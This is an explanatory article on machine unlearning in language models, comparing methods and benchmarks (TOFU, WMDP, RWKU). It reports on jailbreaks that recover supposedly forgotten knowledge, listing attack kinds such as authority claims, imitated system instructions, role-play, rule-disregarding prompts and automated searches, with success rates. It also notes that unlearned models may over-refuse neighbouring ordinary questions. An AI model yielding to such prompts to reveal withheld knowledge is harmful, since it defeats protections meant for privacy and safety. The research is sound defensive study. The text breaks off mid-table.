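# Recovering unlearned knowledge from language models with jailbreaks, and the cost of models that refuse or say "I don't know"

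## What unlearning is and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material, without retraining it from scratch. The idea grew out of privacy law and early work on image classifiers, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The chosen material might be one person's biography, the text of a novel, or technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. But people can often recover supposedly forgotten answers by asking in an unusual way, and a model that learns to say "I don't know" about the forgotten material sometimes says it about ordinary questions too.

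Privacy is the oldest motive for unlearning. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on a crawl of the web may answer questions about that person correctly, and the person may want it to stop. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, and in *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interpret that right as covering information in training samples. They also give copyright as a motive, since models can reproduce passages from memorised books, including the Harry Potter novels.

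Hazardous knowledge raises a different worry because the person asking may be determined to get it. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks regularly defeat these refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer it was trained to withhold. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed removing the knowledge before release, reasoning that a jailbreak could not then extract it.

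Exact unlearning means deleting the unwanted documents from the training data and training the model again from scratch. This is rarely practical. Training a large model costs millions of dollars, the developer needs the full original training set, and each new deletion request would require training again. It is also hard to know which documents to delete from trillions of words of web text. In practice, people use approximate unlearning, a short period of further training meant to produce a model close to the one that retraining would have produced.

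### The objective and the methods

Most methods fit one template. The developer picks a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep, and then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question and $y$ is its answer, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget set and the retain set. The first term, the forget loss, gets smaller as the model moves away from its old answers on the forget set. The second term, the retain loss, gets larger when the model does worse on the material it should keep, and is usually the ordinary training loss. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss, so when $\lambda = 0$ nothing protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

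In one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the weight on the retain loss, from 0 to 5. General performance improved throughout. Forgetting, which they measured by resemblance to a model that had never seen the material, also improved up to a weight of about 2, then got worse. They guess that the retain loss preserves the model's sentence patterns while the forget loss removes the facts, so the model writes normal sentences but lacks the facts, as it would if retrained without the material.

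The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary training loss, so that $\ell_f=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the old answer. With a retain loss added, the method is called gradient difference. This forget loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the answer has gone, and Zhang and colleagues found that this made models produce gibberish.

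Their replacement, negative preference optimization or NPO, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Each training step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the old answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=1$, the weight is about 0.18 when the answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its starting value. NPO is named after preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but NPO uses only the rejected ones.

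Two variants followed within months. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimNPO, which drops the frozen copy of the old model, because measuring distance from that model focuses training too much on answers it had barely learned and too little on those it had memorised well. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) introduced AltPO, which restores the preferred answers. It rewards plausible false answers while penalising the true one, and uses several false answers per question so that the model does not learn to give a single new falsehood with confidence.

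Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which targets the model's internal activations instead of its answers. On forget-set text, training pushes one layer's activations towards a fixed random direction and scales them up, which leaves little information that later layers can use. On ordinary text, a penalty keeps the activations close to their original values.

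Refusal training uses the ordinary training loss but replaces the answer to each forget-set question with "I don't know" or a similar response. The model is trained on these question-answer pairs alongside the retain set.

Other approaches leave the model's weights unchanged. The developer adds instructions or worked examples to the prompt, learns a short prefix that steers the model away from the topic, or filters out sensitive questions before the model answers them. These approaches need little compute, but Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, doubt that they scale as deletion requests accumulate. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested two of these approaches and found that their forgetting scores fell to almost zero as the forget set grew.

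### What an unlearned model replies

After unlearning, a model tends to respond to questions about the forgotten material with a wrong answer, broken text or a refusal. If it once knew that Carmen Montenegro, an invented novelist, writes historical fiction, a wrong answer would be a fluent claim that Montenegro writes romance. Zhang and colleagues got similar replies using NPO with a retain loss. Maini and colleagues give an example of broken text from a model trained with a variant of gradient ascent. Asked about another invented author's plans, it produced half a sensible sentence, then repeated the word "running" over and over. Refusal-trained models answer that they don't know.

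The same unlearning method can produce different kinds of replies, though. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew over heart risks. The RMU model made up a description of the drug. The NPO model repeated strange tokens, although NPO had produced fluent sentences for Zhang and colleagues.

Researchers disagree about which reply is best. Mekala and colleagues favour the fluent wrong answer, because a model that had never been trained on the material would probably make something up too, and because garbled text alerts an observer that something was removed. Gu and colleagues consider a made-up answer dishonest and want the model to say that it doesn't know.

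### Suppression and removal

None of the three replies shows what remains in the weights. The knowledge may be suppressed, meaning that the model no longer gives the answer but the knowledge is still in the weights, or removed, meaning that the weights no longer hold it in any recoverable form. Prompts and filters can only suppress knowledge, because they leave the weights unchanged. With the other methods, it is hard to tell from outside the model which has happened. As Dorna and colleagues point out, language models often fail to state facts that their weights still encode, so a failure to answer is weak evidence of forgetting. Jailbreaks provide a second way to test for the knowledge, and they recover answers from some models that pass the standard tests.

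Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, argue that an unlearned model stays safe when jailbroken, which implies that the knowledge has been removed. But they also concede that RMU changes only three layers and so may obscure knowledge more than it unlearns it.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, survey the field up to mid-2026 and add a level between suppression and true forgetting, where training has weakened the internal traces of the knowledge without erasing them. None of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. That standard is strict, because a model could fail it and still have no knowledge left that anyone could extract. They also match the depth of forgetting to the motive, which seems right. Suppression may be enough for a publisher worried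 about verbatim copying, but they think hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting.

### TOFU

Dorna and colleagues name TOFU, WMDP and MUSE as the most cited and used unlearning benchmarks. MUSE covers news articles and copyrighted books. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for new methods.

TOFU stands for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. They then trained models on the whole set and tested unlearning in three tasks, in which a model must forget 2 authors (40 questions, the 1% split), 10 authors (200 questions, the 5% split) or 20 authors (400 questions, the 10% split).

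The fictional authors in TOFU appear only in training data that the experimenters control, whereas nobody knows how often a real person appears in a web crawl. Using fictional authors also makes the ideal comparison practical, because training a second model on only the retained authors takes a short fine-tuning run. However, TOFU tests the forgetting of facts that a model learned late and briefly. Material from the original training, repeated across thousands of web pages, may respond differently to unlearning.

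Forget quality is the score for how closely the unlearned model matches, on the forget set, the model that never trained on it. The calculation starts with a truth ratio for each question:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrased correct answer}}$$

with all the probabilities adjusted for answer length. A model that gives the correct answer 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average has a ratio of 0.2, and clearly knows something. The correct answer is a paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the exact wording the model saw. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then compares the spread of ratios from the unlearned model with the spread from the never-trained one, and forget quality is the test's p-value. Above 0.05 the test cannot tell the two apart, and researchers count the unlearning as a success.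 In the original experiments, none of the four baseline methods got over that line even on the 1% split.

A p-value is an awkward score because it depends on the number of questions in the test. Mekala and colleagues report p-values for a model before any unlearning, with its knowledge of every author intact. The p-value is about 0.0002 on the 1% split, which has 40 questions, and about $2\times10^{-20}$ on the 10% split, which has 400. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the size of the test. A pass on the 1% split is therefore weaker evidence of unlearning than a pass on the 10% split.

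Model utility measures how well the model still answers questions outside the forget set. Maini and colleagues use three groups of questions, about the invented authors the model should still remember, real authors, and general world facts. For each group they compute the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the reference answer (ROUGE), and a version of the truth ratio. Each of these nine scores is between 0 and 1, and model utility is their harmonic mean, nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

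A single low score lowers the harmonic mean sharply. With eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.1, the reciprocals add up to $8 \times 1.25 + 10 = 20$, so the harmonic mean is $9/20 = 0.45$, while the ordinary average is 0.72. If a model declined most questions about real authors, its responses would share very little wording with the reference answers, and its low score in that area would pull down the overall score.

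Neither score covers the quality of what the model writes about the forgotten authors. Forget quality uses probabilities of prepared sentences, and Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish can do well on it. Model utility leaves the forget set out. Mekala and colleagues filled the gap by having another language model, GPT-4o mini, judge whether replies to forget-set questions were sensible and consistent with the question. Their results for the 10% split, using a Llama 2 model:

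| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible replies on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Refusal training (preference version) | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO passes on forget quality and loses no utility, yet only a fifth of its replies about the forgotten authors made sense. (Mekala and colleagues designed both AltPO and the extra measure, so AltPO's lead in the last column is not a surprise.)

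Dorna and colleagues then tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models with the forget-set knowledge and 30 without it, and checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups. ROUGE scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A model can match much of a reference answer's wording and still get the key fact wrong.

### WMDP

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a test for hazardous knowledge. Researchers were still using it in November 2026, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). It contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so blind guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing a list of dangerous facts, Li and colleagues had experts write questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a part of it, and reviewers removed anything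 sensitive. The score therefore measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly.

In WMDP, unlike in TOFU, the unlearning method never sees the questions. Its forget set is a collection of related papers and code documents, which it must use to remove the model's knowledge of the whole subject. Forget quality can't be measured because there is no model that never learned the material to compare against. Success means accuracy close to 25% on WMDP with little change on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

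By that standard RMU did well. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, it cut accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Of three older methods, the one that most reduced biology accuracy lowered it to 43.8%, and it also lowered MMLU to 51.2%. But RMU reduced accuracy much more on MMLU's virology and computer security sections than on the exam as a whole. Those sections contain neighbouring questions, which are legitimate questions close in subject to the forget set.

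Li and colleagues score WMDP by checking which of the four answer letters the model rates as most likely. The model can't avoid a question by refusing, so the benchmark is a useful check on refusal training. Gu and colleagues found that a refusal-trained model often declined forget-set questions in open conversation but still picked many of the right letters on the biology questions. They call this masked knowledge, and it is a clear case of suppression.

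## The view that unlearning hides knowledge and jailbreaks recover it

Several research groups think that masked knowledge is common after unlearning of every kind, and that refusal training is only the clearest case. They argue that because a prompt does not change a model's weights, whatever the model writes in reply must come from the weights, the prompt or a guess. If the answer was not in the prompt and is too specific to guess, the weights still held it. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *REBEL* that if a model has truly forgotten something, nobody should be able to recover it reliably through prompts alone.

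TOFU suits this argument because its authors are invented, so a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark. Nikolai Abilov is one of these authors. Gupta and colleagues used NPO to unlearn Abilov, then asked how the professions of Abilov's parents had influenced the writing. Their jailbreak did not mention what the professions were. The model's reply included a 27-word sentence from the training data, word for word, about the father's artistic skills and the mother's expertise in sociology. Nobody could guess that. (Their showcase example is less convincing. A model correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author whose surname is Al-Kuwaiti.)

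The argument also implies that a single successful extraction can show that knowledge survived, while a failed attempt shows only that one particular prompt didn't work. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) sets its standard accordingly. For safety purposes, it counts unlearning as a failure if even one method can recover much of the lost accuracy without teaching the model the material again.

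### The 2024 claim and the reply to it

Earlier in 2024, Li and colleagues had argued the opposite, that unlearned models would be safer "even if they are jailbroken". Their evidence on jailbreaks came from only two questions, one from the biology part of WMDP and one from the cybersecurity part. For each, they ran an automated search for a jailbreak on Yi-34B, an open model. The search got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The model unlearned with an early version of their method was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative and treat the result as a sign of resilience. But the search was designed to get past refusals, so its failure could mean either that the knowledge was gone or that the search was the wrong tool for a model that doesn't refuse.

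Łucki and colleagues tested the second possibility by adapting the same kind of search to unlearned models. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, the small open model on which RMU had done so well. The first was the RMU model that its developers had published. Łucki's team made the second with NPO and the third with ordinary safety training, which taught the model to prefer refusals to correct answers on the same hazardous topics. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where blind guessing scores 25%. The last column shows the share of the lost accuracy that the jailbreak recovered, calculated from the other figures.

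| Version of Zephyr-7B | Ordinary prompt | With jailbreak | Lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% |
| Safety training (refusals) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% |

The RMU row is the strongest evidence against the 2024 claim. Li and colleagues designed RMU to hold where refusals fail, but attacks recovered more of the lost accuracy with RMU than with refusals. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, much as safety training does, and they question whether unlearning has any practical advantage. They make a partial exception for NPO, which they think shows signs of deeper unlearning. However, NPO also lowered the score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU barely changed it.

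The experiment does not directly refute Li and colleagues, though, because they were writing about models that people can reach only through a company's service, and the adapted search needs access to the model's weights. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but defend their approach as a test of whether the knowledge has left the weights. They recovered even more by altering the models. They also found that a jailbreak could restore correct multiple-choice answers without restoring useful conversation. When the jailbroken RMU model did talk normally, its answers about the hazardous topics were often wrong and overconfident. So the 53.9% is good evidence that knowledge survived, but weaker evidence that it would have helped an attacker much.

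### The Massachusetts and Microsoft study

Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft avoided the problem of access by using only prompts and replies in their attacks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200 TOFU authors. They then applied NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU to separate copies to unlearn the same two authors, who account for 40 questions.

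They tried eight kinds of jailbreak on every question, which gave 320 replies per method and 1,280 in all. A second language model wrote the jailbreaks and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how much of the true answer it revealed. Their attack success rate is the share of replies that scored above 0.2.

On the standard test, all four methods had succeeded. Forget quality above 0.05 counts as a pass, and SimNPO reached 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, and RMU 0.765. The attack success rates give a very different impression:

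| Kind of jailbreak | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Imitation of system-level instructions | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Hypothetical | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Direct request | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Completing a text | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
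| Structured reasoning | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Average | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The same jailbreaks succeeded 87.5% of the time on the model before unlearning. NPO, the most resistant of the four methods, reduced leakage by less than 15 percentage points, and RMU reduced it by about three. SimNPO had the best forget quality, with an almost perfect score, but still leaked in three-quarters of the attempts. Forget quality is measured only on ordinary questions, so a model can match one never trained on the forgotten material on those questions and still behave quite differently when the question changes.

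The most effective jailbreaks claimed some authority for the request or imitated instructions from whoever runs the system. They averaged 86.6%, almost the rate for the model with no unlearning. Role-play and direct requests each averaged 80%. Direct requests hardly disguise the question, so it is doubtful that an elaborate story adds much. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often the automated judge flags replies to the plain English questions, so it is unclear how much of the leakage the jailbreaks caused.

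Multiple-choice prompts recovered the least unlearned knowledge. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a constrained format may make recovery harder, but at least one prompt in that group offered no options, so the low figures may be weak evidence about real multiple-choice questions.

Weak correlations between the models' leakage scores also support this view, because if most leaks were lucky guesses on easy questions, the same questions should leak from every model. Gupta and colleagues compared scores across the four methods, matching them by question and kind of jailbreak, and found correlations between −0.02 and 0.29, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together. A question that leaked badly after NPO was hardly more likely to leak badly after AltPO. However, inconsistent scoring by the judge would also produce weak correlations, and a human reader disagreed with the judge on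 three of ten replies.

The researchers also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without a jailbreak. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) leaked. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Adversarial framing therefore seems to undo unlearning, while changing the language does not. The comparison is rough, as Gupta and colleagues say, because they used a different measure of leakage for the translations. That measure counts words shared with the reference answer, so it could miss a correct reply in another script. They also don't report the original model's results on the translated questions. If the 3-billion-parameter model could never answer questions about these authors in Hindi, the lack of leaks after unlearning is not evidence that unlearning works in Hindi.

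These results all come from one small model and two invented authors. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested the same 40 questions and also found gradient-based unlearning brittle. A single exchange fully undid SimNPO, although the conversation first supplied some true information about the author. *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, by To and Le, tested material from models' original training. It added automatically generated text to questions about the novels and got distinctive details from models that had seemed successfully unlearned.

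### An automated search for jailbreaks

In February 2026, Rybak and colleagues introduced REBEL, an automated search that uses the replies to earlier prompts to improve later ones. They tested it on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% split. They counted a question as leaked if any prompt in the search recovered the answer.

The table gives the share of questions that led to a leak. The middle column is for repeated attempts without refining the prompt. A model's output is partly random, so repetition can produce rare replies.

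| Unlearning method | Ordinary question | Repeated attempts | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training (ordinary loss) | 0.5% | 3.25% | 22% |
| Refusal training (preference version) | 0% | 4.75% | 22% |
| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.25% | 30% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |

SimNPO had the largest rise, from 2% to 60% of the questions, and most of it needed no search, since repeated attempts alone recovered answers to 45%. Apparently the true answer was no longer the most likely reply after SimNPO but was still common, so a test that takes one reply per question would nearly always miss it.

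Gradient difference leaked least, but when Mekala and colleagues tested it, almost none of its replies about the forgotten authors made sense. A model that writes gibberish about a person will not reveal much about them, regardless of what its weights contain.

These figures are much lower than those from Massachusetts and Microsoft, and they rank the methods differently. RMU leaked the most in the 3-billion-parameter model and the second least here. The studies used different models, splits and thresholds, so neither number gives a general leakage rate for RMU. Gupta and colleagues count a score above 0.2 as a leak, whereas the judge in REBEL treated replies scoring around 0.8 as safe. The studies all show a large gap between how these models perform on standard tests and what a determined questioner can get from them.

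Rybak and colleagues also found that standard scores did little to predict which models would leak, so a developer could not have used them to choose the safer method. SimNPO scored slightly better than NPO on three common measures of forgetting, yet it leaked on far more questions. On WMDP, where REBEL raised one refusal-trained model's score to 93%, NPO leaked more than SimNPO.

### Why refusal training is exposed

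After refusal training, leakage was 0% and 0.5% on ordinary questions, but more than a fifth of the questions leaked under search. Much of this difference arises because the training makes "I don't know" more likely after the forget-set questions and others that resemble them. The effect weakens as questions become less like the training examples, and the model may then fall back on the answer it learned before.

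The version that uses the ordinary training loss teaches the model a new reply but does little to remove the old answer. Rybak and colleagues found that such a model's replies shared almost no wording with the true answers, which would look like excellent forgetting on a standard test. But when they supplied the true answers and measured the probability the model assigned to them, the average was still 0.55.

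One remedy is to penalise the true answer as well, as the preference version does. This brought the answer's average probability down to almost zero, yet REBEL still recovered answers to 22% of the questions from both models. The penalty evidently worked for the wording used in training but did not carry over to other wordings. The middle column of the table supports this, since repeated attempts with an unrefined prompt recovered answers to only 3% to 5% of the questions from the two refusal-trained models. Repeating the prompt was enough to recover answers from SimNPO, but the refusal-trained models mostly gave them only when the wording changed.

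Developers of refusal methods know about the problem. *RULE* (2025) describes a method whose refusal examples cover passages from the forget set and questions derived from them, but not paraphrases or indirect references. The paper calls this a "generalization gap" and proposes adding reinforcement learning to address it, rewarding the model for refusing appropriately in its own replies.

Changing a question's format can be enough to get past a refusal. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that refusal-trained models that handle both images and text may decline an open question about a person but still pick the right answer from a list. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in text-only models on WMDP. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a similar difference between formats with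 RMU, which does not train models to refuse.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues also show that open and multiple-choice questions can give very different results even without refusal training. Their models had learned about invented people from profiles with photographs. One existing unlearning method changes only the weights most relevant to the material it targets. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, it cut the score for open answers about the forgotten people from 0.573 to 0.260, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%. Testing with open questions alone would have suggested substantial forgetting.

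Indirect questions can also recover unlearned knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three language models and found leaks through some questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as those that identify a person by one fact and ask about another. This is more worrying than a jailbreak for anyone who wants personal data deleted, because a curious user could ask such a question without trying to bypass the unlearning.

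Refusals can withstand some jailbreaks. The method in *ICCU* (2026) puts refusal rules in the model's context instead of training refusals into the weights. The refusal rate on material the model was meant to forget stayed about the same under role-play prompts and prompts that told the model to disregard its rules. False refusals also stayed low. The weights are unchanged, so the model still has the knowledge, but resistance to these two common kinds of jailbreak may be all that some developers need.

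### The methods that held

The case for hidden knowledge is weaker for some unlearning methods than for others. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on the WMDP biology questions, using models from three families. They rephrased and translated the questions, removed or replaced technical terms, gave worked examples and added irrelevant text, but did not run an adaptive search.

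Only one method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), clearly failed to withstand jailbreaks. ELM had reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but adding irrelevant text in another language raised it to 57.3%. On standard tests, ELM would have looked successful, because the model kept its general abilities and gave 90% of its answers in the required format.

The seven other methods showed no comparable recovery. They fall into two groups:

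- RMU, PullBack & proJect (PB&J) and representation rerouting held, and the models kept roughly their original scores on a short version of MMLU.
- Tamper attack resistance (TAR), gradient difference, representation noising and a version of RMU with adversarial training also held, but the models' general scores fell. Jang and colleagues suspect that part of their resistance comes from this wider loss of ability.

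The paper's title is broader than its evidence of superficial removal, which comes mainly from one of eight methods. Jang and colleagues also argue that answer format explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. In their tests, only 40% of the RMU model's replies were in the required format, and about 40% of those were correct, which is better than chance. Counting every badly formatted reply as a random guess gave the model an overall score of around 30%, so some of its apparent ignorance was a failure to answer in the required format. But when they scored the answer letter the model rated most likely instead of the text of its reply, accuracy was usually about the same. They take this as evidence that refusals and bad formatting were not hiding knowledge in the models.

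RMU probably left the knowledge in the model despite those results, because Łucki and colleagues had already regained 70% of the accuracy that it took from Zephyr-7B, the same model that Jang and colleagues used for their main comparison. The most natural explanation is that RMU resists rewording by hand but not a search adapted to it. The adapted search settles whether the knowledge is still in the weights, but rewording by hand is closer to the real risk for a developer who runs a chatbot and wants to know what most users could get from it.

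Comparisons between methods can also favour the researchers' own method. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) rewrote the WMDP cybersecurity questions as four kinds of jailbreak. Steering the model's activations without changing its weights had lowered accuracy to 29.9%, and the jailbreaks raised it to between 33% and 42%. The paper's own method, which changes the weights, had lowered accuracy to 23.9%, and under the jailbreaks it stayed at or below 25%, the level of guessing. The difference fits the idea that only changing the weights can remove knowledge. But the researchers wrote one set of jailbreaks in advance and did not adapt them to their own method, and RMU had also looked safe until someone adapted an attack to it. The same doubt applies to PB&J and representation rerouting. Both resist simple rewording, but the knowledge could be either removed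 or only suppressed, in which case a better attack would be needed to expose it.

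## The view that forgetting can be made to withstand prompts

People who design unlearning methods tend to draw a narrower conclusion from these failures. NPO, SimNPO and ordinary refusal training all train on the forget-set questions as written, and their objectives don't reward forgetting when the questions are asked another way. The models may leak only because they learned exactly what their developers trained them to do. If so, a better objective should produce forgetting that holds when the prompt changes, and several groups have tried to design one.

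### Training against recall

One defence would be to collect jailbreaks and train the model to resist each of them. But there are far too many possible prompts to collect, and searching through them is slow. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, avoid the search by working inside the model. Whatever a jailbreak's wording, it can affect the answer only by changing the model's activations. Their method, latent adversarial unlearning, makes small changes to the activations directly and trains the model to forget in spite of them. It repeats four steps:

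1. The model processes a forget-set question through its first few layers.
2. The training procedure finds a small change to the activations at that point that makes the old answer more likely.
3. With the change still in place, it adjusts the model's weights to make the old answer unlikely again.
4. It moves to new questions and finds a new change, because the last one may not work on the updated model.

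As a formula:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\kappa}L\big(\pi_{\theta_2}(\pi_{\theta_1}(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_1}$ is the part of the model that runs before the change is applied, $\pi_{\theta_2}$ is the part that runs after it, $\delta$ is the change and $\kappa$ is the limit on its size. $L$ is the loss on the old answer $y$, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. The inner minimum pushes the model towards recalling the answer, and the outer maximum makes it forget. The size limit matters because a large enough change could make the model give almost any answer, even one it had never learned.

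Yuan and colleagues added these steps to gradient ascent and NPO and tested the modified methods on RWKU, a benchmark in which models must forget real, famous people but keep closely related knowledge. The table gives the percentage overlap in wording between the true answers and those of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Forgotten people | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|
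| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO, latent adversarial version | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 46.3 | 76.5 |
| NPO with a retain loss, latent adversarial version | 21.4 | 70.5 |

Both latent adversarial versions cut the remaining overlap by more than half. On RWKU's adversarial questions, the score fell from 35.3 for plain NPO to 12.0. Gradient ascent benefited much less, improving by 9% to 18% on this model.

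The paper's abstract puts the loss of neighbouring knowledge at less than 11.6%, but that is relative to the ordinary versions of the same methods, which had already lost some. Compared with the original model, the neighbouring score fell further, by 28% without a retain loss and by about a fifth with one. Some versions lost more than 11.6% even against the ordinary versions. On Llama 3.1, for example, latent adversarial gradient ascent scored 41.3% lower on neighbouring questions than plain gradient ascent.

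It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes specifically from training the model to resist recall. Yuan and colleagues found that even a small random change to the activations, not designed to bring back the answer, improved forgetting, so some of the benefit may come from training under any kind of disturbance.

### A bounded loss

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, a paper they later revised, locate the problem in the loss function. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". That makes it a form of refusal training, which leaked badly under REBEL's search, but JensUn uses a different loss. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

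$$\text{JSD}(P\parallel Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\parallel M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\parallel M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$P$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word), $Q$ is the target distribution, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an older measure of the same kind. On the forget set, $Q$ puts all the probability on the next token of "No idea". On the retain set, $Q$ is the original model's distribution, so the loss preserves the original answers, including any that were wrong.

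The divergence is always between 0 and $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Gradient ascent has no such lower limit. With JensUn, the forget loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model answers "No idea" with certainty, so developers can train for longer without ruining the model.

A floor can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ordinary loss in refusal training has one too. The other difference is at the start of training. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the target token, the total push on the model's output scores is

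$$2(1-q)\ \text{ for the ordinary loss, and }\ q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}\ \text{ for JensUn.}$$

Before unlearning, a model hardly ever replies "No idea". If $q$ is 0.001, the ordinary loss exerts a push of about 2.0 and JensUn exerts one of about 0.007. The retain loss exerts no push at first, because the model has not yet changed. The ordinary loss therefore makes large changes before the retain loss opposes them, and Singh and colleagues found that the quality of the model's general responses dropped early and never recovered. JensUn's push starts small, so it grows together with the push from the retain loss.

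To test it, they wrote questions on five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, which models had learned about in their original training. The answers are names, dates and places that are hard to guess. Each of the 100 forget-set questions had 15 rephrasings, and the model was given each one both alone and after a few unrelated worked examples. A correct answer to any version counted as a failure to forget. Compared with asking each question once, this much stricter test raised the measured accuracy of one unlearned model by 43 percentage points.

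The results below are for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. Response quality compares the model's replies to general requests with the original model's, and 0.5 means they are equally good.

| Method | Forgotten questions answered | Neighbouring questions answered | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
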